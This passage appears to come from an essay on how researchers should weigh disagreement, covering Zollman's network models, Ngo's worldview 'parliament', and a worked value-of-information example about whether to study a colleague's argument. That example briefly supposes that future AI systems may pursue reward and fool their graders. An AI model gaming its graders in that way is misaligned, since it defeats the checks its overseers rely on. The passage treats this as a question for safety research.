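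Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who builds computer models of scientific communities, found in 2007 that groups can communicate too much. In his models, scientists choose between two methods, test the one they think is better and share the results with their neighbours. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on a method faster, but were more likely to choose the worse one. An early run of unlucky results could persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody would be testing it.

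In 2010 Zollman compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. In Zollman's models, stubborn scientists can also keep an unpopular method in use, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected does badly.

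Sarita Rosenstock and two colleagues reported in 2017 that the advantage of having fewer connections appears only in a narrow range of cases, where the two methods are especially hard to tell apart. Questions about the motives of future AI systems may well be that hard. Even then, a researcher can keep an unpopular idea alive without hiding her results or ignoring her colleagues. She can share everything, give the idea a credence of 0.3 and work on it anyway. Barnett describes a similar attitude in philosophy. He defends one answer to a well-known puzzle in decision theory because it seems right to him, although so many able philosophers reject it that he would probably bet against it.

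### Weighing advice instead of credences

Ngo has proposed a different way to handle a colleague whose whole worldview conflicts with one's own. He uses "worldview" broadly, to include a scientific paradigm, an ideology or one person's way of seeing a subject. When a researcher can't merge two worldviews, he thinks she should work out what she ought to do according to each and combine the advice, rather than average their credences. He calls the combined plan a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

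He pictures a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate. Delegates get votes according to how useful their worldview's advice has been, and use them on the decisions that matter most to them. They can often compromise by dividing a budget. Each side can usually get more than half the value of the full budget from half the money, because it can fund its best projects first.

Ngo argues that people who average credences one question at a time lose track of how the answers fit together. For example, one worldview might imply that you would easily get into MIT but regret going, while another implies that you would be happy there but have almost no chance of getting in. If you average the two answers to each question, you seem to have a fair chance of getting into a place you would like fairly well, even though both worldviews imply that you shouldn't put much effort into applying.

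He makes the same point with numbers. Suppose your own worldview gives a new plan a 90% chance of working and earning $1,000. Experts give it a 10% chance of working and think that it would then earn only $100. If you trust both equally and average the chances and the payoffs separately, the plan is worth

0.5 × $550 = $275

If a plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on the experts' view, the average is $455. Ngo concluded that all-things-considered credences shouldn't guide action.

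Another participant replied that this was no reason to give up on such credences. Suppose something sticking out of the ground may be a box of treasure or a boulder, and a box would be easier to dig up. To decide whether to dig, you multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of getting it out if it is, and then by its value. You can treat Ngo's plan in the same way. Its overall chance of working is 50%, but if it does work, your worldview is nine times as likely to be right as the experts'. The average payoff if it works is therefore

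0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

and half of that is $455. So the all-things-considered credence of 0.5 was correct, and the mistake was to multiply it by a payoff of $550 that ignored what success would show. Ngo's example is still a good warning to anyone who knows only the 0.5, because she cannot recover the right answer from it.

Ngo also suggested that plans which defy a consensus tend to be worth more if they succeed, roughly in proportion to how unlikely they are to succeed. A third participant doubted this, giving the example of a new landing technique that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable. It might kill everyone on board if it failed, and there would be little to gain even if it worked.

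A critic on LessWrong made the more basic objection that most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things, so two of them seldom conflict. When they do, the critic argued, a person should examine both worldviews to find out why. Suppose Yudkowsky's outlook implies that aligning AI will be hard and Shah's implies that it won't be, while each has done well on other questions. The critic thinks a person should then say that one of them fails in this case and that she doesn't yet know which. Ngo agreed that examining the worldviews works better when possible, but said he was writing about people who lack the time or ability.

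He also conceded that delegates would need to understand each other very well to bargain in the best way, and the researcher doesn't understand her colleague that well. She can still use a simple version. If her colleague's outlook recommends a different project from hers, she might give that project one day a week without choosing an exact credence for the outlook.

### When understanding is worth a week

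She could also spend the time learning his argument. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who will update by conditioning can never expect to make a worse decision by looking at free evidence first. But learning the argument takes time, so she needs to know how much it is likely to improve her decision.

Take the researcher at 0.36, who sees a 40% chance that her colleague's argument will take her to 0.6 and otherwise expects to fall to 0.2. She can continue with her current project, or switch to one that makes graders harder to fool, which matters much more if systems pursue reward. Suppose a week of each is worth the following, in arbitrary units:

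| Project | If systems will pursue reward | If they won't |
|---|---|---|
| Current project | 5 | 5 |
| Grader project | 10 | 2 |

At a credence of 0.36, a week on graders is worth 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 = 4.88, slightly less than 5, so she should continue as she is. If the argument persuades her, a week on graders will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and she should switch. If it doesn't, she should stay. Once she has heard the argument, each week of work is therefore worth on average

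0.4 × 6.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.72

Learning the argument takes a week and gains her 0.72 in every later week, raising each from 5 to 5.72. If she has 20 weeks left, she can expect 19 × 5.72, or about 109, by learning it first, compared with 100 if she doesn't. With six weeks left, she can expect 28.6 compared with 30, so she should keep working. The two options are about equal at eight weeks, or at eleven if there is a 30% chance that she will fail to understand the argument.

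Spending the week on the question is worth nothing for this decision if no result would change what she does. Suppose the grader project were worth only 6 a week if systems pursue reward. Even at a credence of 0.6, the project would be worth 4.4, so she would continue with her current project whatever she learned. A question may not be worth a week of her time even if it is important and her credence in it is badly wrong.

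Now suppose she reaches 0.6 without hearing the argument, because several colleagues she trusts accept its conclusion. If only her credence mattered, she should switch to graders. But if she would achieve only half as much on a project whose purpose she doesn't fully understand, a week of it is worth 3.4 to her, and she does better to stay where she is, even if she believes her colleagues.

One person's week of study can also help several people. Suppose she and a friend face the same choice with six weeks left, and that joining the same project wouldn't make either one's work less useful. If they both keep working, they can expect 30 each, or 60 in total. If she studies the argument for a week while the friend works, and then explains it well enough for the friend to use it too, she can expect 28.6 and the friend 33.6, or 62.2 in total. The week of study would not be worthwhile for either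 of them alone, because it would lower that person's expected total from 30 to 28.6.
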